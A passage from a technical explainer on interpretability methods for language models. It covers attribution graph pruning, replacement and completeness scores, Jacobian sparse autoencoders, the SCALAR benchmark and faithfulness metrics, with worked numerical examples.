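The 205-node graph has a loss of 2.94, an increase of 0.23. During training, the original network had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its total compute. Braun and colleagues also report a loss of 2.84 with random masks, but those masks leave many of the unimportant subcomponents partly in place, so 2.84 isn't the loss of a 205-node graph.

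Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 barely changes the loss, which fits Braun and colleagues' remark that the predicted importances are largely binary. Raising it to 0.5 keeps fewer subcomponents and increases the loss by about another 0.07. Braun and colleagues suggest training the predictor to give a range of cut-offs, so that one decomposition could provide both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

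### Few nodes can still interact densely

As with SAE features, the L0 of subcomponents doesn't measure how many of the possible edges the network uses. Given the layer averages above, a single position has about 14,000 pairs of active subcomponents in different layers, not counting pairs within a layer or across positions.

The two penalties act on nodes, so training does not directly encourage sparse interactions, though it might do so indirectly. Braun and colleagues found preliminary signs that subcomponents in MLPs interact more simply than they might have, and speculate that many interactions would make it hard to ablate many subcomponents safely. However, they call a short list of active parameters only a proxy for their goal of a short description of the computation, which can't be measured without edges.

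### Building and pruning an attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the transcoder's errors, and the candidate next tokens. The errors have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function, so one can calculate what share of that input came from each source.

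Braun and colleagues build a similar graph from subcomponents. Their edge from $c'$ to $c$ has the weight

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and the star means that they block gradients through all other subcomponents, which leaves only the direct effect. Because of the factor $g_{c'}$, an unimportant subcomponent has no outgoing edges, even if its activation is large.

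Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs in five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total entering the same node. In the resulting matrix $\hat A$, the entry $\hat A_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: $B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Score each node by its total influence on the candidate next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
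4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together hold about 80% of the total score.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its entry in $\hat A$ times the score of the node it enters, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together hold about 98%.

With these settings, the number of nodes usually falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. If the remaining nodes are as densely connected as the others, removing nine-tenths of the nodes removes about 99% of the edges. In that case, the edge threshold removes about four-fifths of the remaining edges but only 2% of the edge score.

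The number of edges kept at a given threshold depends on how evenly the scores are spread. If five edges hold 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the total, a threshold of 98% keeps four of them and a threshold of 80% keeps two. If 100 edges hold 1% each, the same thresholds keep 98 and 80. An edge count at a fixed threshold therefore measures how concentrated the scores are, but it also depends on the threshold, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as arbitrary and chose to keep the graphs readable.

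They show what happens to one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, as the node threshold changes. The last column is the largest number of edges that a graph with that many nodes could have:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Maximum edges |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 351 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |

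Completeness measures how much of the graph's influence does not come from errors. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 raises completeness by 0.17, but it also gives the graph over four times as many nodes and nearly 19 times as many possible edges.

Influence seems a reasonable basis for pruning. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives $+3$ from one source and $-3$ from another, each source gets half the influence, even though together they contribute nothing.

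The diagrams that people read are even smaller. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" and feed into the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues draw them as one box. They group features by hand because no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. Because of this grouping, the number of boxes is a poor measure of the underlying graph's size.

### Replacement and completeness scores

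A small graph is less useful if much of its influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, and Zhuo and colleagues write out the formulas. Let $E$ be the token embeddings, $F$ the features and $t$ the predicted token. The replacement score is the share of the influence on $t$ that starts at the prompt and passes only through features:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\in E} B_{t,e}$$

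The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ with inputs, let $f_v$ be the share that doesn't come from errors. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the prediction:

$$f_v = \sum_{u\in E\cup F}\hat A_{v,u}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The predicted token itself has a weight of 1 in this average.

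This invented graph has five nodes: one word of the prompt, two features, one error and the prediction. Each row shows where a node's input comes from.

| Node | Word | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature 1 | 1.0 | | | |
| Feature 2 | | 0.6 | | 0.4 |
| Prediction | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Two paths lead from the word to the prediction. The path through feature 1 alone carries $1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.3$, and the path through features 1 and 2 carries $1.0 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the replacement score is 0.6. The error supplies the other 0.4, with 0.2 reaching the prediction directly and 0.2 through feature 2.

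For completeness, the error-free shares are 1.0 for feature 1, 0.6 for feature 2 and 0.8 for the prediction. Feature 1 has an influence of $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ on the prediction, and feature 2 has 0.5. This gives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.5 + 1} = \frac{1.7}{2.1} \approx 0.81$$

In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. If we prune feature 2, the replacement score falls to 0.3 and completeness to about 0.46.

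Completeness is usually higher than the replacement score because it counts the non-error share of each node's input, while the replacement score counts only paths that avoid error nodes at every step. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, only about $0.8^n$ of the influence along paths with $n$ steps avoids error nodes. This helps explain why two graphs built by Ameisen and colleagues, one with a cross-layer transcoder and the other with a separate transcoder for each layer, had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). In another pair of graphs, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Combining these path lengths with the first pair's completeness, the rough formula gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to that pair's replacement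 scores.

Shorter paths thus raise the replacement score even when each step is no more accurate. They may also misrepresent the model's computation. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. If the model does build up this signal over several layers, the graph with the better score omits those steps.

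### What Cross-Layer TopK changes

Zhuo and colleagues rank a token's features across all 36 layers together and keep the top 360, so some layers can use more than others. An ordinary TopK transcoder would use the same number in every layer. To rank a feature, they multiply its activation by the size of everything it writes to later layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, ended up with the most features. Layer 16 had about 14 on average, while the last layer had fewer than one.

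They compared the resulting graphs on 100 prompts, leaving out those where the next token was easy to predict:

| Transcoder | L0 | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Batch budget | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Equal budget per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

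The fairest comparison is between the two transcoders with an L0 of 360, since neither uses more active features than the other. Sharing the limit on active features across layers modestly raised the replacement score, by 0.04, and completeness, by 0.008. Cross-Layer TopK also scored higher than JumpReLU on both measures, with 20% fewer active features.

The batch-budget transcoder matched the equal-budget transcoder's replacement score with 20% fewer features, so of the two, only the batch-budget transcoder lies on the Pareto frontier of L0 and replacement score. It looks weak on scores alone because they don't reflect its smaller number of features.

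JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger L0, which gives influence more routes through features. Reconstruction error is therefore an imperfect guide to the quality of a graph, although transcoder training usually relies on it. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried training directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy. Their software typically gives replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are higher than any in the table, but the models and prompts differ, so the numbers are hard to compare.

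### Which attention heads carry an edge

Both scores take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well and still leave out the main part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

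An edge between two positions can also run through many attention heads, so a single edge in the graph may represent dozens of mechanisms. A researcher can measure one head's contribution by recalculating the edge with that head's path blocked and checking how much the weight changes.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* tries to reduce this number by retraining the model. Every attention head gets a gate for each pair of positions, and a closed gate blocks that connection completely. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss to a target close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections with a target loss of 3.50, up from an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept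 0.44% with a target of 2.29, up from 2.25.

The team then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared attribution graphs for a prompt whose correct completion is the opposite of "large". In the sparse version, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution between the features for "large" and the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original. All five heads read from the position of "large" and wrote to the last position, so they worked in parallel and were easy to describe.

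The typical gain is smaller. Over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90% of an edge's attribution, and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs, which are single connections between two positions within a head. Gating had closed all but about one in 450 of these connections, but the number that mattered for an edge fell by much less, so most of the closed connections probably contributed little to begin with.

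Ablation without transcoders gave similar results. On a prompt where GPT-2 must copy a sequence of letters, nine heads explained 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, while the original model needed 61 heads. Over a wider set of tasks and both models, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the originals' circuits. These smaller circuits come from retrained models, so they don't describe how the original models work.

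### Why small changes switch edges on and off

A graph of active features depends on which features count as active, and many features are close to the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this in TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. A feature's margin is how far its score must move for the feature to enter or leave the selection.

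Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 0.90, 0.52 and 0.50. A small change lowers the second score to 0.49. The second feature's activation drops from 0.52 to zero, and the third's rises from zero to 0.50. All the second feature's edges disappear from the graph and the third's appear, although no score moved by more than 0.03.

Removing one active feature often changes which features are active in the next layer. Li tested this on five public pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia language models, setting one active feature in the earlier layer to zero. The set of active features in the later layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When removing a feature changed the set, the features that switched on or off accounted for about three-quarters or more of the total squared change in activations.

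The jump comes mostly from the selection rule. In a pair of SAEs with ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU's threshold can produce similar jumps. Cross-Layer TopK applies a shared limit to the number of active features across layers, so a feature in an early layer can drop out because one in a later layer has become stronger.

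An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same top $k$ features stay selected after an intervention, so it misses features that enter or leave the selection. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top $k$ again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

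Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behavior. Li wrote both sets of predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features switch, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's true activations do, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error offsets the excess. Much of the switching therefore reflects how the SAE divides up the activations, and the network itself may have changed very little.

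### How much of a graph survives a new training seed

Near-ties also matter when researchers train the same kind of SAE more than once. Li trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six random seeds, with 16,384 features per layer and $k = 32$. Every seed has the same L0 limit, but the features and edges can still differ.

To compare two seeds, Li tried to rebuild one seed's graph from the other's. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the graph's total squared size, so a perfect rebuild scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0. Matching each feature to at most one feature from the other seed scored 0.22. Li's sparse maps, which express each feature's vectors as a combination of a few vectors from the other seed, scored 0.57. Only a fifth of the directions that features write to had a good match in a single feature, so a one-to-one comparison misses most of the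 shared structure.

Those scores cover all features, active or not. For the features active in the first seed, the sparse maps scored 0.85 when they could use every feature in the second seed, but only 0.47 when they were limited to the second seed's active features, as a normal attribution graph is. The drop was almost as large for two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data, so the starting weights can't be the only cause.

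Most of the missing structure was just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of the second seed's inactive features that were closest to being active recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. A comparison of graphs from two seeds should therefore include the features that narrowly missed selection, because leaving them out would count many near-ties as real differences.

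## Measuring the Jacobian between active features

The Jacobian between the active features on either side of an MLP measures how strongly each input feature affects each output feature. Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which Farnik and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, use this measurement during training to learn features with fewer strong connections. The method doesn't require choosing a task, but it covers only one MLP at a time.

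### Training two SAEs around an MLP

The training has four parts:

1. Put one SAE on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. Each keeps its $k$ largest activations.
2. Express the MLP as a function from input features to output features. Take the active input features $s_x$, decode them into a vector, run the MLP, and encode the result as output features $s_y$.
3. Differentiate that function. Write $G$ for its Jacobian, with $G_{ij} = \partial s_{y,i} / \partial s_{x,j}$.
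4. Add the absolute values of $G$'s entries to the training loss.

In symbols, the function in the second part is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input features, $d_x$ is the input SAE's decoder, $f$ is the MLP and $e_y$ is the output SAE's encoder. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |G_{ij}|$$

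where MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error. At most $k^2$ entries of $G$ can be non-zero, so the last term is $\lambda$ times their average size. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives two ordinary SAEs. There is no penalty on the features' activations because $k$ already limits how many are active.

Farnik and colleagues first trained the output SAE on the MLP's response to the reconstruction $\hat x$. This made training unstable, since the output SAE's data changed whenever the input SAE did. They switched to the MLP's response to the true input.

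### Why a k-by-k block is enough

With 32,000 features on each side, $G$ has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But with $k = 32$, only the 1,024 entries per token between active features can be non-zero. An output feature well outside the top 32 stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. On the input side, $\tau_k$ leaves $s_x$ unchanged, because $s_x$ already has only 32 active features, but it sets to zero the derivatives for switching on a 33rd, which the SAE could never do.

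For a standard MLP with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the remaining block has a closed formula:

$$G_{\text{active}} = \underbrace{W^{\text{enc}}_{y}\,W_2}_{k \times m}\;\underbrace{\operatorname{diag}\bigl(\phi'(z)\bigr)}_{m \times m}\;\underbrace{W_1\,W^{\text{dec}}_{x}}_{m \times k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $z$ is the vector of their inputs, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. The encoder and decoder matrices include only the rows and columns for active features. From right to left, the formula gives how strongly each input feature affects each neuron's input, how sensitive the neuron's output is to its input at the current value, and how strongly that output affects each output feature.

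This takes three matrix multiplications instead of $k$ backward passes. On Pythia-70m, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs separately at 33 minutes each.

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two branches together, and the published formula doesn't cover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski differentiate the gated MLP in Google's Gemma models, $W_{\text{down}}(\sigma(W_g x) \odot W_u x)$. By the product rule, its Jacobian is

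$$W_{\text{down}}\Bigl[\operatorname{diag}\bigl(\sigma'(W_g x)\odot W_u x\bigr)\,W_g + \operatorname{diag}\bigl(\sigma(W_g x)\bigr)\,W_u\Bigr]$$

which would replace $W_2\operatorname{diag}(\phi'(z))\,W_1$ in the formula above. So extending the calculation is easy, though whether the penalty would find equally sparse connections in a gated MLP is a separate question.

### Total size and threshold counts

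A Jacobian entry between two active features is almost never exactly zero, because that would require the contributions of all the MLP's neurons to cancel. L0 would therefore be close to 1,024 on every token, even if most of the connections were very weak. Farnik and colleagues instead report the share of the $k^2$ entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.01.

Training penalises something different, the L1 mass, which is the sum of the absolute values. Two matrices with the same L1 mass can have different numbers of edges:

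$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Matrix | L1 mass | Entries above 0.01 | Entries above 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Each output depends on one input in $A$ and on both inputs in $B$, but the penalty is the same for both matrices. The threshold count distinguishes them at a threshold of 0.01, but at 0.6 it wrongly ranks $B$ as sparser.

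An L1 penalty can still encourage sparsity if something else stops the matrix from shrinking. The squares of $A$'s entries add up to 2 and those of $B$'s to 1. Scaling $B$ so that its squares also add up to 2 gives entries of about 0.71 and an L1 mass of 2.83, so $A$ now has the smaller penalty. In training, the need to reconstruct $y$ helps prevent the shrinking.

The team tried about a dozen other penalties, according to its post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. One called SCAD did slightly better than L1, but the paper uses L1 for simplicity. The SCAD penalty stops growing once an entry is large enough. If it levelled off at 0.5, every non-zero entry in the two matrices would receive the same penalty, and $A$ would have half the total penalty of $B$.

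### The scale problem

The size of a derivative depends on the units of the feature. If we multiply an input feature's activations by $c$ and divide its decoder vector by $c$, the reconstruction and the MLP's computation don't change, but the feature's column in $G$ shrinks by a factor of $c$.

Suppose an input feature's connections to three output features are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.005. Their L1 mass is 0.065, and two exceed the edge threshold of 0.01. With $c = 5$ they become 0.008, 0.004 and 0.001. The L1 mass falls to 0.013 and none counts as an edge, although the feature's effect on each output is the same as before. Rescaling an output feature causes the same problem in the other direction, since multiplying its activations by $c$ multiplies its row of $G$ by $c$.

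Unless the scale is fixed, training could therefore reduce the penalty just by changing it. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 at the start of training and after each step. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which compares features from different SAEs, uses the same convention and rescales the activations to compensate.

Fixing the decoder's length fixes the scale of the input features, but the scale of the output features can still change. Their encoder appears in the formula for $G$ and has no fixed length, so training can make $G$ smaller by shrinking the encoder, though this worsens the reconstruction of $y$. This may partly explain why reconstruction worsens almost entirely in the output SAE as $\lambda$ grows. Farnik and colleagues report this asymmetry but don't explain it.

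Unit-length decoders also don't make thresholds comparable between networks, because activations differ in size from one network to another. For each pair of connected features, Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the entry over many tokens. The median of these averages was 0.0087 in one layer of Pythia-70m and 0.0007 in one layer of Pythia-410m. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore close to the typical entry in the smaller model but about 15 times the typical entry in the larger one. We can't tell from the threshold count whether the 410m model has sparser connections or just smaller entries.

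*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* suggests dividing $G$ by a norm that depends mainly on its largest entries before counting, so that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the count. Two candidates are the L4 norm (the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers) and the largest absolute value. A reader proposed the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but the team had decided against L2 because it depends too much on the many small entries.

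Normalising the whole matrix doesn't undo the rescaling of a single feature. Take

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and count the entries above one-tenth of the largest. There are two. If the first input feature's activations become 20 times smaller, its column becomes 8 and 0.6, the cut-off rises to 0.8, and only one entry passes. The normalisation therefore works only in combination with fixed decoder lengths.

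A more direct fix is to multiply each entry by the input feature's activation, as attribution graphs do. The product $G_{ij}\,s_{x,j}$ stays the same when one factor grows and the other shrinks by the same proportion. Dividing by the total entering each output feature then removes the output's scale too.

A few directions can dominate even with a sensible normalisation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this when they compared Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma. After each MLP, Gemma has a normalisation layer that multiplies every output channel by a learned number. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with those numbers dominated the comparison, so Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the Jacobians without that scaling.

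Farnik and colleagues checked whether their penalty only made the entries of $G$ smaller. If it had, all the norms would have fallen at about the same rate. If it had removed weak connections and kept the strong ones, L1 and L2 would have fallen while L4 and the largest entry stayed about the same. In Pythia-70m they found mostly the second pattern, with a slight overall shrinkage. This is better evidence of sparsity than the threshold counts, because rescaling the whole matrix can't produce that pattern.

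The strongest connections are also much larger than the rest. In Pythia-410m, one pair of features responds to the part before the apostrophe in contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The Jacobian entries for this pair reach about 0.39, hundreds of times the typical value in that layer.

### Jacobian sparsity against downstream loss

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser Jacobian and worse SAEs. Farnik and colleagues trained SAE pairs with different values of $\lambda$ and plotted the share of Jacobian entries above 0.01 against downstream loss. For each SAE, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and divided the increase in prediction loss by the increase from setting those activations to zero. They then averaged the two results.

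For small $\lambda$, the pairs behaved like ordinary SAEs. At intermediate values, the Jacobian became much sparser with only a slight increase in loss. At large values, above about 1 in Pythia-160m, every measure of quality got worse. The chosen values were $\lambda = 0.5$ for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and $\lambda = 1$ for the smaller models. At these settings, a language model given descriptions of the features could predict where they were active about as well as it could for ordinary SAEs.

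This frontier measures how much the penalty worsens reconstruction, but not the effect of deleting the weak connections, because the evaluation leaves them all in place. Even if 900 entries are each below 0.01, their combined effect might matter, and the plotted loss wouldn't show it.

### The control on randomly re-initialised networks

If a method found equally sparse connections in a network with random weights, the sparsity would probably reflect the SAEs more than anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues had earlier raised this concern about ordinary SAEs, whose features scored about as well for interpretability on random transformers as on trained ones.

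Farnik and colleagues also ran their method on Pythia models with re-initialised weights. The trained networks had a smaller share of large Jacobian entries than the re-initialised ones, with both ordinary SAEs and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also made a bigger difference in the trained networks. They conclude that sparse connections are at least partly learned.

However, this comparison applies the same fixed thresholds to networks whose weights can differ in size. A reader commenting on the team's post imagined training that only shrank the MLP's output. If the output shrank tenfold, every entry of $G$ would too, and the trained network would look sparser while computing the same thing at a smaller scale. The team agreed that it should report more data on this comparison. The control is only suggestive until a scale-free measure shows the same gap.

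### Does a derivative predict a large change?

A derivative describes only the effect of small changes. An output feature might barely change when an input feature changes slightly, but change a lot when that input feature is removed. The Jacobian entry would then be near zero despite a real connection.

Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from an input feature's activation, where the median activation is 2.5. If the relationship is linear, the output feature should change by exactly the size of the Jacobian entry. Of the 10 million pairs tested in Pythia-410m, 97.7% matched this prediction almost exactly. They also traced the output over a wide range of input values for 10,000 sampled pairs. The relationship was linear for 88% of these pairs and shaped like a JumpReLU, with a jump from zero, for 10%.

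Most of the failures had a near-zero Jacobian entry but a large actual change, typically because the pair was near the jump and subtracting 1 switched the output feature off. The test therefore fails where features enter or leave the active set. In Li's results on SAE graphs, removing one active feature usually changed which features were active in the next layer, which suggests that such failures are common when all the output features are considered.

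The 97.7% is also less reassuring than it sounds. With 1,024 pairs per token, a 2.3% failure rate means about 24 wrong predictions per token, and a sparse graph might have only a few dozen edges on that token. Most entries in a sparse Jacobian are also tiny, so many of the successes are cases where the derivative correctly predicted almost no change.

The sampled pairs include only features that were already active, which leaves out any output feature that would have switched on. The test also changes one input feature at a time, so it can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose an output feature equals $a \times b$ and both inputs are 2. The derivative with respect to each input is 2, so the Jacobian correctly predicts that setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 4. Adding the two predictions gives a drop of 8 for removing both, but the output can only fall from 4 to 0. Gated MLPs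 multiply two branches together, so they might have more interactions of this kind than the MLPs in Pythia.

### SCALAR: deleting the connections

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, a benchmark for SAEs, measure connections by removing them. Given an earlier SAE and a later one, they score the pair as follows:

1. Rank every possible edge between the two SAEs by importance.
2. Keep only the top $n$ edges, for 35 values of $n$ from 1 to 262,144.
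3. For each $n$, compute each later feature using only the earlier features still connected to it, with the others set to zero. Feed the result through the rest of the model.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over 50 prompts.
5. Plot KL divergence against $n$ and take the area under the curve. A lower score is better.

The ranking uses integrated gradients. With activations $s$ in the earlier SAE, the importance of feature $j$ to feature $i$ is

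$$a_{ij} = s_j \int_0^1 G_{ij}(t\,s)\,dt$$

This averages the derivative along a straight path from zero to the actual activations, rather than taking it at one point. Multiplying by $s_j$ removes the dependence on the input feature's scale. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points and take the root mean square over 576 samples, which gives one ranking for all prompts.

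The toy model in most of their experiments has 512 features per ordinary SAE, and so $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ possible edges. Dividing the area by that number gives the average KL divergence over all graph sizes. Half of the graph sizes in this average keep more than half of the possible edges, which is too many for a person to read. An excellent 500-edge graph therefore does little to improve the score of a pair of SAEs.

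They compare ordinary TopK SAEs, Jacobian SAEs and their own Staircase SAEs. In a Staircase SAE, each layer reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds a block of new ones. Many features pass through a layer unchanged, and separately trained SAEs may divide up the same information differently before and after it, creating edges that don't reflect real computation. In the Staircase SAEs, 55–75% of a layer's active features came from earlier layers.

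The toy model is a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. For the Jacobian SAEs, Fillingham and colleagues had to replace its normalisation layers with a simpler function that acts on each number separately, because computing the Jacobian of ordinary normalisation at every training step took too much computation. Attention's Jacobian is much larger, because attention links every position to every other. They estimate that the full Jacobian of attention in GPT-2 Small would take up 2.25 terabytes, so Jacobian SAEs can't be trained across a whole transformer block.

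### Where Jacobian SAEs fell short

The direct comparison between TopK and Jacobian SAEs covers the toy model's four MLPs. Fillingham and colleagues tried 12 penalty strengths and used the best one for each layer:

| Layer | TopK score | Jacobian SAE score | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | +602% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | −24.5% |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | −9.6% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | +14.1% |
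| Total | 348,000 | 345,000 | −1% |

The Jacobian SAEs did better in the middle layers and worse in the first and last. The paper reports an overall improvement of 8.54%, but that figure adds scores in units of 10,000 to scores in units of 100,000 without converting them. With the units corrected, the improvement is about 1%. The percentage change in layer 0 is large but hardly affects the total.

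Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best penalty strength, or that the outer layers may be harder to make sparse. A second version of the score helps separate these explanations. It measures KL divergence from the model with both SAEs in place and all edges kept, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstruction.

On this version, a strong penalty reduced layer 0's score from 8,510 to 1,990, so the connections there did become sparser, and the damage came from reconstruction. A penalty weaker than those tested might work. In layer 3, all 12 penalty strengths made even this score worse, which fits the idea that the layer resists the method. The trade-off is clearest in layer 2, where the strongest penalty cut the second score by about 90% but raised the main score to more than 2.5 times its original value.

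### Sparser per edge or sparser overall

Fillingham and colleagues also report a relative score for Staircase SAEs, because reusing earlier features makes each SAE larger. This score divides the area by the number of possible edges. Across the toy model's MLPs, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges as a TopK pair, and across whole transformer blocks it has 2 to 20 times as many.

With the same correction to the units in the toy model, the changes from TopK to Staircase SAEs are:

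| Location | Change in area | Change in relative score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toy model, MLP with its normalisation and skip connection | −3% | −52% |
| Toy model, whole transformer block | +64% | −72% |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP with its normalisation and skip connection | +23% | −39% |

In the paper's toy models, the relative score improves by 59.67% and 63.15%. Almost all of the gain in the first row comes from dividing by twice as many edges. In the other two rows, the area got worse, and the relative score improved only because of the division. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can inflate the relative score, while the plain area can favour small SAEs with dense connections. The number of edges needed matters more to someone reading the graph than the number that might have existed, so the plain area seems the better guide here.

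The Staircase features were no harder to interpret individually. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features from each type in GPT-2 Small, human judges preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

The GPT-2 scores are weaker evidence about sparsity. They come from three prompts and graphs of at most a million edges, out of about 600 million possible for the TopK pairs. Dividing the areas by a million gives an average KL divergence between 6 and 10 for both types of SAE. At that level, the model's predictions have little in common with the original ones, so the scores compare graphs that mostly fail to reproduce the model's behavior.

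## Measuring faithfulness and drawing the frontier

The horizontal axis of a frontier plot is a count of nodes, edges or active features. The vertical axis is a measure of faithfulness, usually reconstruction error, added cross-entropy, KL divergence or a normalised task score. These measures can rank the same two graphs differently, and so can different ways of summarising the curve.

### Reconstruction error, added loss and KL divergence

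Reconstruction error compares activations at a single layer. If $y$ is the layer's true output, $\hat y$ is the output that the decomposition gives and $\bar y$ is the average output, the normalised error is

$$\frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

with both sums over many token positions. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always giving the average scores 1. The measure is cheap and doesn't need a task, which makes it useful for comparing two SAEs on the same layer. It doesn't measure what the error does to the model's output.

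Added cross-entropy does. Let $p_N$ be the full network's probabilities and $p_C$ the probabilities after the graph replaces it. Over $n$ positions, where $x_t$ is the token that really came next,

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl[\log p_N(x_t) - \log p_C(x_t)\bigr]$$

This is in the same units as the model's training loss and works on any text. But it uses only the probability of the right token. KL divergence compares the probabilities of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

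$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_N \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_v p_N(v)\,\log\frac{p_N(v)}{p_C(v)}$$

Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and two graphs try to reproduce the network's prediction:

| | Right token | Second token | Third token | Added cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Graph 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Graph 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.29 | 0.10 |

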